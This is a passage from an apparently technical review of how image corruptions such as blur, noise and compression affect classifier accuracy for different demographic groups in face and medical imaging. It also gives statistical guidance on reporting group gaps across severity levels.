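| | GroupDRO | 95.7% → 91.3% | 93.0% → 90.5% | 2.8 → 0.8 |
| | FairSAM | 97.3% → 95.3% | 94.1% → 91.4% | 3.2 → 4.0 |
| Big nose by age, level 3 snow | Ordinary | 85.7% → 84.6% | 71.7% → 63.1% | 14.0 → 21.5 |
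| | GroupDRO | 79.8% → 79.1% | 71.4% → 66.4% | 8.4 → 12.7 |
| | FairSAM | 85.7% → 81.8% | 74.8% → 69.8% | 10.9 → 11.9 |
| Gender by age, level 5 noise | Ordinary | 74.0% → 56.9% | 83.0% → 62.9% | −9.0 → −6.0 |
| | GroupDRO | 73.3% → 54.9% | 79.7% → 46.8% | −6.4 → 8.1 |
| | FairSAM | 78.4% → 63.7% | 90.8% → 75.4% | −12.4 → −11.7 |

GroupDRO's results on FairFace show that a smaller gap on clean images may not carry over to noisy ones. The method reduced the clean gap from 9.0 to 6.4 points, but under noise, accuracy for group $b$ fell to 46.8% and the order of the groups reversed, which no rescaling of accuracy can undo. However, GroupDRO left the smallest gap in the noisy hair test, so how well it worked depended on the task and the test conditions.

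FairSAM had the lowest degradation disparity (the difference between the groups' losses in accuracy) in all three tests. On FairFace, the disparity was only 0.7 points, but the accuracy gap between the groups was 11.7 points, the largest of any method in that test. Both groups lost about 15 points, so noise barely changed the original gap. FairSAM still had the highest accuracy for each group under noise, so it would be the choice on FairFace for someone who cares most about the worst-served group, but not for someone who wants equal accuracy.

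In the nose test, the accuracy gap between the groups under snow was 9.5 points smaller with FairSAM than with ordinary training. About 6.7 of those points came from better accuracy for group $b$, which had done worse, and 2.8 from worse accuracy for group $a$.

Dai and colleagues also tested FairSAM at all five levels of snow. In their graph, FairSAM has the lowest degradation disparity of the SAM-based methods at every level, with similar accuracy. At level 3 in the nose test, its disparity was 1.0 point, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 points for the three other SAM-based methods. The graph omits GroupDRO and plots disparity instead of each group's accuracy, so readers cannot see whether the groups' accuracy curves cross.

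The main tables give averages over three training runs without standard deviations, which Dai and colleagues say are usually below 0.1%. Their later checks on FairFace show more variation. With the recommended settings, the standard deviation of accuracy under noise was 0.5 points for one age group and 1.1 for the other. With other values of $\rho$, it reached about 3 points. FairSAM's 0.7-point lead over the next-best method in worst-group accuracy on FairFace could easily be due to chance, but its 9-point lead over ordinary training in the noisy hair test is much harder to attribute to chance.

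### Which group loses more

The results are most consistent for age. In every comparison that Dooley and colleagues made, corruption harmed face detection more for older people than for younger people. Young people also fared better under blur and compression in Joshi and colleagues' self-matching test. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the loss of fine facial detail explains this gap, but that explanation is less convincing for detection, which does not require telling one older person from another.

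The direction of the gender gap differs between detection and verification. Detectors usually did worse on masculine-looking people, while Majumdar and colleagues' verification networks did worse on women under blur and salt-and-pepper noise. The photographs also differ, since MORPH contains standardised portraits and some of the photographs in the detection study show whole scenes. The verification test checks results against known identities, whereas the detection study compares each program's output with its own output on the clean image. Running both tasks on the same photographs at the same severity levels would show how much of the reversal comes from the task.

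The direction of the gap between skin types also depends on the corruption. Blur and strong brightening harmed verification more for lighter-skinned people. The strong JPEG compression that Yucer and colleagues tested harmed it more for darker-skinned people, and covering the nose usually did too. Opposite effects can cancel when averaged over corruption types, which may be one reason the pooled odds ratios for skin type in face detection are so close to 1. An auditor who reported only the pooled ratio could miss a large disadvantage for lighter-skinned people in overexposed pictures and another for darker-skinned people in compressed ones.

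## Evidence from medical images

A disease classifier usually gives each image a score and reports the disease when the score passes a set threshold. A corruption can do harm by making the scores of sick and healthy patients harder to tell apart or by pushing scores across the threshold. Accuracy combines the two effects, but they need different remedies.

### Chest X-rays under five corruption types

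Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained disease detectors and altered the test images in five ways. They raised and lowered brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma, and added Gaussian blur. (Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power. A power of 2 darkens mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves black and white unchanged.) They applied each change at six levels, producing 30 altered versions of the test set.

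Islam and colleagues trained the X-ray detectors on 76,205 images from CheXpert, a collection from a Californian hospital. They tested the detectors on 38,240 other CheXpert images and about 55,000 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They compared White, Asian and Black patients, and women and men, on two of the 14 labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They also trained skin-lesion classifiers on ISIC, a collection from five sites, and compared patients by sex and age.

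Two of the four network designs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other two, ViT and Swin, are transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

On clean X-rays, the models performed almost equally well across groups, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On CheXpert, DenseNet's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88 for every group on both labels, and ViT's was between 0.87 and 0.89.

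The AUROC of all four designs also stayed fairly steady under most corruptions. But at the fixed threshold, sensitivity (the share of images with the condition that the network flags) and the false positive rate (the share without it that the network flags) rose or fell together, and the shifts differed between groups. These shifts were much larger for DenseNet and ResNet than for the two transformers, and they varied by label. Islam and colleagues highlight Black patients as an under-represented group for whom the test revealed a disparity.

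An invented example shows how the error rates can change while the AUROC stays the same. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 0 for healthy patients and mean 2 for sick patients, and the threshold is 1. A corruption then raises every score by 0.1 in group $a$ and by 0.5 in group $b$.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, either group | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
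| Corrupted, group $a$ | 86% | 18% | 0.92 |
| Corrupted, group $b$ | 93% | 31% | 0.92 |

The network still ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it now raises far more false alarms in group $b$. Accuracy would be a confusing measure here because the group that scores higher depends on how many patients are sick. Accuracy is 82% for group $a$ and 72% for group $b$ if one patient in ten is sick, but 86% and 91% if nine in ten are.

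The study by Islam and colleagues shows differences between groups at a moderate setting, but not at which levels the real gaps opened or how large they became. They plotted only the settings −2 and +2, because performance changed steadily in one direction as the corruption got stronger. That is a good reason to omit levels when plotting one group's performance, but not when looking for a gap, which can grow and then shrink while both groups get steadily worse. They also show the group results under corruption only as graphs.

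### What pretraining changed

To test whether the transformers' stability came from their design, Islam and colleagues retrained DenseNet and ViT from random weights, without first training them on ImageNet photographs. This changed no group's AUROC by more than 0.01 on clean CheXpert images, but ViT became substantially less robust under corruption.

Clean AUROC alone would have given no reason to prefer the pretrained ViT. Islam and colleagues suggest that pretraining may matter more than architecture, though two networks are limited evidence for that. Pretraining also made a difference on clean skin images, where ViT's AUROC for the oldest patients was 0.82 with it and 0.77 without.

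Adding changes of brightness, contrast and gamma to the training images made DenseNet more stable under the same changes, but ViT remained more robust overall. The extra training also worsened results for women with some architectures, and on skin images it reduced robustness to some corruptions at some sites. A developer who adds corrupted images to training should therefore repeat the comparison between groups, even if overall robustness has improved.

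The advantage of ViT over DenseNet held up in further checks with different random seeds and on CheXphoto, a collection of photographed X-rays.

### One threshold for every group

The pattern of equal ranking and unequal error rates also appears on clean X-rays. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested it on a much larger scale in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They took nine public networks that turn an X-ray into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on each network's features for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a separate validation set.

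| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

In the typical model, a difference in AUROC had to exceed about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR, or 0.065 in CheXpert, to count as significant. The zeros in the first row therefore do not prove that the models ranked every group equally well. Lotfinia and colleagues report these limits and warn against reading a non-significant result as equality.

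They recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model. This takes little compute and, on clean images, directly addresses the differences in error rates. But they tested no corrupted images, and Islam and colleagues' results suggest a problem. If a corruption shifts two groups' scores by different amounts, thresholds that equalise the error rates on clean X-rays will no longer do so on dark or blurred ones. In the invented example, both groups needed the same threshold before the corruption, but afterwards group $b$ needed one 0.4 higher than group $a$.

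### The gap between the sexes on corrupted X-rays

The same distinction matters for the chest X-ray result of Dai and colleagues. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 0.9 points on clean images to 14.5 on corrupted ones, but the change was larger than the difference between these two figures because the group that had been slightly ahead fell behind. That group lost 18.0 points and the other lost 2.7, a degradation disparity of 15.4 points.

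The paper does not report the type or level of corruption used in this test, or which sex had which result. Without the type and level, readers cannot place the result on a severity curve or judge whether a hospital would ever receive such images.

As in the hair-colour test on faces, only separate false-positive and false-negative rates could show what went wrong. The network may have lost the ability to recognise fluid in one sex's X-rays, or it may have started predicting fluid too often for both sexes, which would lower accuracy more for the sex with fewer cases. The result is therefore weak evidence that corruption harms one sex more than the other.

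The effect of noise also depends on the disease. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested graded levels of two kinds of X-ray noise: quantum noise, from chance variation in the number of photons reaching the detector, and electronic noise, from the detector's circuits. On a task involving oedema (fluid in the lungs), electronic noise lowered AUROC by as much as 0.462, while quantum noise lowered it less. Results for one kind of noise and one disease can therefore be a poor guide to others, even for patients as a whole.

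### Blurred mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) compared two groups defined by what the doctor is looking for, microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium in the breast. Soft-tissue lesions are larger and less sharply localised, and include masses, asymmetries and distortions of the tissue. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms containing both and showed them to ten radiologists and five networks.

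The blur filter weakens an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Its strength is set by a wavelength, measured in millimetres on the breast. The filter leaves 61% of the original strength at that wavelength and less at shorter ones. The eight blurred settings ranged from 0.17 mm (mildest) to 4 mm (strongest), making nine severity levels with the unblurred original. Earlier work had found that radiologists begin to notice blur from about 0.4 mm of movement.

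All ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw an exam only once, at a randomly chosen severity level, because remembering a clearer version would have influenced a second reading. The networks could classify every exam at every level.

To compare these incomplete readings with the networks' complete ones, Makino and colleagues used a logistic model. If $p$ is the probability that reader $r$ calls case $n$ malignant at blur level $s$, then

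$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_g+\mu^{(n)}+\gamma_{s,g}+\nu_{r,g}.$$

Here $g$ is the kind of lesion, and $b_g$ is the general tendency to call that kind malignant. The term $\mu^{(n)}$ allows for a case that looks unusually suspicious or unsuspicious, and $\nu_{r,g}$ allows for a reader who is unusually likely or unlikely to call that kind malignant. They fitted the model separately to radiologists and networks.

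The severity-by-group term, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of blur at each severity level on each lesion type. Because it varies by lesion type, the model can represent a 1 mm blur that lowers readers' confidence about microcalcifications but not about soft-tissue lesions. A single term $\gamma_s$ would force the effect to be the same for both. If $\gamma_{s,g}$ is −1, blur multiplies the odds of a "malignant" answer by about 0.37, which lowers a probability of 80% to about 60%.

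That term describes confidence rather than correctness, since a reader could become less willing to call any breast malignant. Makino and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant cases remained, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions).

| | Microcalcifications | Soft-tissue lesions |
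|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Confidence and separation fell | Almost no effect |
| Networks trained on clean images | Confidence and separation fell | Confidence and separation fell |
| Networks trained on blurred images | Both still fell, slightly less | Separation held steady |

Even on microcalcifications, separation declined differently for radiologists and networks. Radiologists' separation fell steadily over the milder blurs and then levelled off, while the networks' separation held steady at first, then fell and kept falling under the strongest blurs.

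The last row of the table shows that networks trained on equally blurred images still did worse on microcalcifications, so blur had removed information they needed. On soft-tissue lesions, retraining on blurred images largely eliminated the loss. Those images still contained enough information, as the radiologists' steady results also suggest, but the networks trained on clean images had learned to rely on fine detail they did not need.

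Makino and colleagues then tested where that detail was. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 exams, and the researchers blurred either the inside or the outside of the marked regions. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring only the outside reduced the networks' separation about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions that the radiologists found most suspicious.

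None of this would have been visible in a pooled analysis. When Makino and colleagues treated all lesions as one group, radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when someone merges them. These invented losses of separation, in points, show how it can happen:

| | Microcalcifications | Soft-tissue lesions | Equal numbers of both |
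|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Networks | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The main weakness is that the exams contained only 26 malignant microcalcifications and 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. Ten radiologists read the soft-tissue lesions across nine levels, which gives only about 33 readings per level. If they caught 80% of these lesions, the standard error at each level would be at least 7 points, so the finding of "almost no effect" rules out a large loss but not a moderate one. The finding is more convincing because the retraining experiment supports it without relying on the radiologists.

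### Skin tone without reliable labels

For skin images, the obvious groups are patients with lighter and darker skin, but many collections do not record skin tone. Islam and colleagues could compare ISIC patients by age and sex but not by skin type. Researchers sometimes try to fill the gap by calculating skin tone from the photograph, usually with the individual typology angle:

$$\mathrm{ITA}=\frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\frac{L^*-50}{b^*},$$

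where $L^*$ is the lightness of a patch of skin, from 0 to 100, and $b^*$ is its yellowness. Lighter skin gives a larger angle.

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) tried to label 342 close-up photographs of skin lesions by skin tone, but abandoned the method. They inspected the images labelled "Dark" and found that many were dark because of shadows, hair, the lesion's pigment or flaws in the photograph. They therefore reported no accuracy by skin tone for these images.

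Under the formula, a patch with $L^*=65$ and $b^*=15$ has an angle of 45 degrees, which counts as light in the usual scheme. If a shadow lowers $L^*$ to 50, the angle becomes 0 and the same skin counts as brown. This would be especially damaging in a corruption test, because the tester would be grouping patients partly by image quality. An apparent gap between skin tones could then be a gap between well-lit and badly lit photographs. Calculating the angle from the clean image would stop the added corruption from moving patients between groups, but it would not correct for shadows already in the original.

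Attia and Mukherjee tested networks on a separate set of 100 images of darker-skinned patients, half of which showed melanoma. A network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions correctly classified 84.8% of the original test images and 64.0% of the new ones. But a network trained on a larger, unbalanced collection was more accurate on the new images (82.0%) than on the original ones (74.3%). The new images also came from other sources, so the difference in skin tone cannot explain these results by itself.

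They argue that much of the first network's loss comes from unfamiliar images. Its accuracy was 81.0% on the 63 images whose features resembled the training data. This helps locate the cause, but it does not help patients whose photographs are among the other 37, since the classifier still gives them an answer.

The study's most controlled test kept each lesion and replaced the skin around it with each of six synthetic tones in turn. Across 150 lesions, the balanced network changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of lesion-tone combinations, and in 5.4% after it was trained on images with replaced backgrounds. These changes show that the network had been using the surrounding skin as evidence. The test does not measure accuracy for darker-skinned patients, because the same mole would have a different colour and contrast on real dark skin.

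Better labels exist, but for few images of dark skin. Fitzpatrick17k assigns each photograph one of six skin types on a scale doctors originally developed to describe how skin reacts to sun. According to *CIRCLe* (2022), it contains 11,060 images of the three lighter types (I to III) and 4,949 of the three darker ones (IV to VI). Lotfinia and colleagues combined test images from Fitzpatrick17k and a smaller collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, which gave them 2,394 images of types I and II but only 689 of types V and VI. They found no significant difference in AUROC by skin type on clean images, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.074 to be significant.

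A tester could apply graded corruptions to these same photographs. If 100 of the 689 images showed a malignant lesion and the classifier detected 80 of them, the detection rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A tester who plotted missed cancers on dark skin against severity would therefore see a large gap but could easily miss one of 5 points.

### From one hospital to another

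Even a carefully measured gap between groups may not be the same at another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six methods to train 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, then tested them on X-rays from five other collections. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the label "no finding", that rate is the share of sick patients whom the network classifies as healthy.

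Networks that performed well overall on MIMIC-CXR also tended to perform well on other datasets. The gaps between patient groups were much less predictable. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between the gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on other datasets was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones on other datasets. Of 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

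One network, trained on CheXpert, wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at nearly the same rate there, with a difference of 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Yang and colleagues split such changes with a simple identity. If $E_g$ is a group's error rate, then

$$E_b^{\text{new}}-E_a^{\text{new}}=\big(E_b^{\text{old}}-E_a^{\text{old}}\big)+\big(E_b^{\text{new}}-E_b^{\text{old}}\big)-\big(E_a^{\text{new}}-E_a^{\text{old}}\big).$$

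The last two brackets are the groups' separate losses. Their difference is a signed version of degradation disparity, with a new hospital in place of a severity level. A developer who closes the gap at the original hospital has addressed only the first bracket.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing networks whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps on other datasets than choosing the network with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. The study did not test blurred or noisy images, so it does not show whether such networks would also treat groups equally on those.

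More recent work shows that pooling patients from different hospitals can also create gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues did this, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital that recorded race. All the Hispanic patients in the comparison came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so the pooled race differences were partly differences between hospitals.

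Studies also disagree on the direction of the sex gap, even on clean images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and the Spanish collection PadChest. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC in CheXpert or ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, seven of their models for detecting an enlarged heart had a higher AUROC for women than for men. The two studies used different networks and measures, so the sex gap on clean images seems to depend on the model and the medical finding as well as the hospital.

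Changes under corruption may carry over between datasets better in some settings than in others. Islam and colleagues saw similar shifts in error rates when they applied the same corruptions to CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. On skin images, however, overall performance differed considerably between the five sites. Two American hospitals are too few to show that a severity curve measured at one hospital will hold at another, particularly if the hospitals' X-ray machines produce different kinds of noise.

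## Reporting group results at several levels

A hospital that wants to check a published severity curve on its own images has to repeat the original test. It often can't, because many reports omit the exact corruption settings, the number of images in each group, or the results at most severity levels. Including these details also helps readers judge whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce.

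### Decisions to make before the test

Testers should choose the corruption types, severity levels and groups before they see any results. ImageNet-C offers 75 combinations of type and level, so a tester who looks first can usually find one with a large gap and another with almost none. Testers should also decide in advance where the severity scale ends, using a rule such as a minimum human accuracy, and how many images a group needs to get its own row.

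A report that gives a severity level, such as "level 3", should also give the details others need to repeat the test: the noise strength or blur radius, the program and its version, the size of the images when the program altered them, whether it saved them as JPEGs afterwards, and the random seed used for each image's noise pattern or patch of frost.

If the report is about a training method rather than one finished classifier, the tester should also train several copies with different seeds and show how much the gap varies between them. A single copy may be unusually good or bad on corrupted images, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelation.

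Rerunning an analysis can change its conclusions more than the factor under study does. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used census tables to compare methods for making predictions fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the analysis with every label present and a new seed, which also changed the people in the sample, changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time. Tomar therefore wants every such rate reported beside the rate for a plain rerun. For an image test, that means reporting how much the gap between groups varies across seeds beside how much it changes across corruption levels.

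### A model table

The invented results below are for a classifier that chooses among ten labels, tested under defocus blur. Every image shows a different person. The labels are equally common in both groups, so the chance level is 10% for each group. The ± figures are 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Level | Group $a$ (5,000 images) | Group $b$ (200 images) | Gap | Change in gap from level 0 | Odds ratio | People, $a$ and $b$ |
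|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 1 ± 3.3 | – | 1.21 | 98%, 98% |
| 1 | 94% | 91% | 3 ± 4.0 | 2 ± 3.1 | 1.55 | 98%, 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 6 ± 4.9 | 5 ± 4.3 | 1.87 | 97%, 96% |
| 3 | 88% | 77% | 11 ± 5.9 | 10 ± 5.6 | 2.19 | 95%, 94% |
| 4 | 78% | 62% | 16 ± 6.8 | 15 ± 6.8 | 2.17 | 90%, 85% |
| 5 | 55% | 42% | 13 ± 7.0 | 12 ± 7.3 | 1.69 | 62%, 48% |

Without the row for level 0, readers could not tell whether blur caused the gap or whether it already existed on clean images. Here the gap at level 0 is 1 point with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the test does not show that the groups are equal on clean images.

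The table gives each group's accuracy because the gap can shrink even when both groups get worse, as it does between levels 4 and 5. It also gives the odds ratio, a relative measure, because whether the disparity appears to grow can depend on the scale. Up to level 3, the gap and the odds ratio both grow. From level 3 to level 4, the gap grows by another 5 points but the odds ratio barely changes, so a report should not claim without qualification that the classifier became more unequal between those levels.

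The last column shows how much of the gap could come from the pictures. At level 4, people do 5 points worse on group $b$ and the classifier does 16 points worse. If the tester had decided in advance to stop where people's accuracy on either group falls below 80% of its clean value, here 78.4%, level 5 would be past the limit. It can stay in the table, but the tester should not count its gap as a failure of the classifier.

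A full ImageNet-C test needs 15 such tables, which belong in an appendix or a data file. The main text can show one graph per corruption type, with a severity curve for each group, shaded margins of error, a line at chance level and, if available, a curve for human performance. If one label is much more common in one group, each group needs its own line showing the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

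Reports on disease classifiers should give sensitivity and the false positive rate alongside accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, with image counts and 95% intervals for every group. Accuracy was 83% ± 2 for Black patients (1,164 images) and 87% ± 1 for White patients (12,635 images). But the network detected 60% ± 6 of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 43% ± 2 among White patients, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. The X-rays were not corrupted, so the table covers only the equivalent of level 0.

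### How certain a gap is

If every image shows a different person, the 95% margin of error on a group gap is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A_a(1-A_a)}{n_a}+\frac{A_b(1-A_b)}{n_b}}.$$

With 5,000 images at 90% accuracy in group $a$ and 200 at 80% in group $b$, the margin of error is 5.6 points, so a measured gap of 10 points could reflect a true gap from 4.4 to 15.6. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group. Ten times as many images of group $a$ would reduce the margin only to 5.5 points, while four times as many of group $b$ would reduce it to 2.9.

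The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. If a classifier labels all 200 of a group's images correctly, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, although a classifier with a true error rate of 1.5% would get the same result about one time in twenty. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem.

Several images of one person carry less information than the same number of images of different people. Suppose the 200 images in group $b$ show 50 people, four images each, and the correlation between correctness on two images of the same person is 0.5. The variance of the group's measured accuracy is then $1+(4-1)\times0.5=2.5$ times as large as it would be with 200 independent images. This is equivalent to having 80 independent images, and the margin of error on the gap grows from 5.6 to 8.8 points.

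The change in the gap between two levels needs its own calculation, because the same images appear at both levels. Let $u$ be the share of a group's images that the classifier gets right at level 0 and wrong at level $s$, and $v$ the share that go the other way. The group's loss of accuracy is $u-v$, and the variance of that loss is

$$\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n}.$$

The variance of the change in the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances. The model table uses a $v$ of 1% throughout, which makes $u$ at level 2 equal to 4% for group $a$ and 9% for group $b$. The gap has then grown by 5 points, with a margin of 4.3. A tester who treated the two levels as separate sets of images would get a margin of 5.9 and could not rule out that the gap had stayed the same. Judging the change from the two gaps' separate margins can therefore miss a real change.

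Resampling, or bootstrapping, handles repeated people and repeated images together. The tester's program

1. draws people at random from each group, with replacement, until it has as many as the original group;
2. takes all of each person's images, at every corruption type and level, along with the classifier's answers;
3. recalculates the accuracies, the gaps and the changes in the gap;
4. repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

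Resampling people, each with all of their images, preserves the links between those images. If one person can have images in both groups, as when the groups are bright and dim photographs, the people should be drawn from a single list. A logistic model with a severity-by-group term, like the one Makino and colleagues fitted to readings of mammograms, can also estimate how the gap between groups changes with severity. Neither method covers differences between training seeds or between hospitals. Measuring those requires more networks and more hospitals.

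### The worst of 300 results

A test with 15 corruption types, five severity levels and four groups produces 300 accuracies, or cells, in addition to those on clean images. Reports tend to highlight the lowest cell, but some cell will look bad by chance even if nothing is wrong. If the classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every cell and each cell has 200 images, the standard error is 2.8 points. If the cells were also independent, the lowest of the 300 would typically be about 2.9 standard errors below the true value, at roughly 72%. Real cells share images, so their errors tend to be correlated and the lowest will usually be less extreme. On average, though, the 95% confidence intervals for about 15 of the 300 cells will still miss the true value.

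*CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing face classifiers, shows how hard it can be to interpret the worst group's result. It groups photographs by demographic attributes such as race and age and by conditions such as lighting and image quality, then ranks the combinations by accuracy. On UTKFace, a ResNet-50 classified gender correctly in 92.3% of all photographs but only 65.9% of those in the worst combination, a gap of 26.4 points.

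The paper sets a minimum size for a combination but does not report that minimum or the number of photographs in the worst combination. Under three different training methods, the worst accuracy was 65.91%, 70.45% and 72.73%, which match 29, 31 and 32 correct answers out of 44. This suggests that the worst combination held 44 photographs. If so, its accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but the true shortfall could be much smaller than 26 points.

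The same numbers make the improvement from retraining look less impressive. GroupDRO reduced the shortfall from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but 2.9 points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. The other 6.8 points would amount to three more correct photographs, if the same 44 were tested before and after retraining. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applies a stricter test, in which a method does no harm only if every group does at least as well as under carefully tuned ordinary training.

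The simplest statistical correction for the number of cells, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 300 tests, 5% becomes 0.017%, and the multiplier in the margin of error rises from 1.96 to 3.76. The 5.6-point margin on the gap becomes 10.8, so a gap of 10 points would no longer count as clear evidence of a difference. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the cells share images.

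The bootstrap can produce a better multiplier. For each resample, the program finds the cell that has moved furthest from its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 3.76. It is usually smaller because the calculation uses the actual overlap between cells.

Retesting the worst cell on fresh data is even more convincing. The tester can find the worst cell using half the people, then measure only that cell on the other half. If its true accuracy is 80% and it scored 72% by bad luck, the second result will average 80%. The second half involves only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But each half has fewer images, and a small group may not have enough to split.

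Chance also affects which group has the lowest accuracy. In Tomar's census tests, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in the seed. One method for equalising error rates changed it in 73.4% of the cases that the audit had flagged, only 15 points more, so much of the apparent shift in harm between groups may be due to chance. A report on images should likewise give the share of bootstrap samples in which each group comes last, not just the group that came last in the original data.

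### Choosing the groups

The size of a gap depends on how finely the tester divides people. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) tested four networks on each of two collections of skin-lesion photographs. With three skin-tone groups, the gap in accuracy between groups averaged 10.4 points. With six groups, it averaged 16.6 points and was larger than with three for every network on both collections.

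Part of this is arithmetic. A group's accuracy is the average of the accuracies of its parts, so splitting it can never bring the best and worst results closer together. Results for small groups also vary more by chance. Suppose a classifier that is 80% accurate for everybody is tested on 600 images. Three groups of 200 would typically differ by about 5 points from best to worst, and six groups of 100 by about 10. The 16.6-point figure is therefore not simply a more accurate version of the 10.4-point one. Paxton and colleagues suggest that very small groups caused some of the largest increases, which were in F1, a score that combines missed cancers and false alarms.

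A good result for one part of a broad group can hide a bad result for another. Paxton and colleagues avoid fixed group boundaries by fitting a smooth curve of accuracy against skin tone, with an uncertainty band. A tester could fit a curve like this at each severity level, using skin tone measured on the clean images.

Categories also matter in training. Critics say the usual scale of six skin types distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) combined the six types into three pairs and trained a separate network on each pair. Another network, trained on a mixture of types I to IV, had an AUROC of 0.84 on types I and II, compared with 0.87 for the network trained on those types alone. The study does not show how merging groups affects a measured gap. Its test set also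 had only 50 images per pair, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

Combinations of attributes are worth reporting in separate rows when they have enough images, because a classifier can perform equally well on women and men, and on light and dark skin, but badly on dark-skinned women. However, dividing the data this way quickly leaves few images in each group. If a tester divides 200 images of dark skin by sex and six age bands, each group has about 17 images, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of 19 points. Tomar leaves out combinations with fewer than 25 people, but even 25 gives a margin of about 16 points. A sensible report lists the combinations that are too small to judge, with their counts, because omitting them without mention would hide the people about whom the least is known.

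The groups that matter most may not appear in patient records. Bissoto and colleagues used a program to sort the X-rays into 15 groups with similar internal features. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, a wider spread than across groups based on patient records. Some groups consisted largely of side views or of patients with tubes and other devices. But the program also sorted the images by the network's predictions, which can produce extreme error rates without any medical cause. In the worst group, the network predicted an enlarged heart for almost every image, so it correctly identified 98% of the real cases but only 2% of the healthy patients. Testers can use such a program to find possible groups, but they should then define the groups without the predictions and check them on new patients.

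### Images without a group label

Many collections don't record skin type, age or sex for every image, and testers often drop the images without these labels, as Shah and colleagues did. This is harmless only if the dropped images resemble the rest. A clinic may be least likely to record skin type when it is busy, which may also be when its photographs are worst.

A row for "unknown" is easy to add to every table and helps to show whether labels are missing at random. They probably aren't if accuracy falls faster with severity for the unlabelled images than for the labelled groups. The tester can also calculate how much the missing labels could change a group's accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right on 160 of group $b$'s 200 images and on 180 of 300 unlabelled ones. If all 120 of the unlabelled errors belonged to group $b$ and none of the right answers did, its accuracy would be 160 out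 of 320, or 50%. If all the right answers belonged to group $b$ and none of the errors did, it would be 340 out of 380, or 89%. The true accuracy is probably far from both limits, but readers who see only the 80% can't tell how much it depends on the missing labels.

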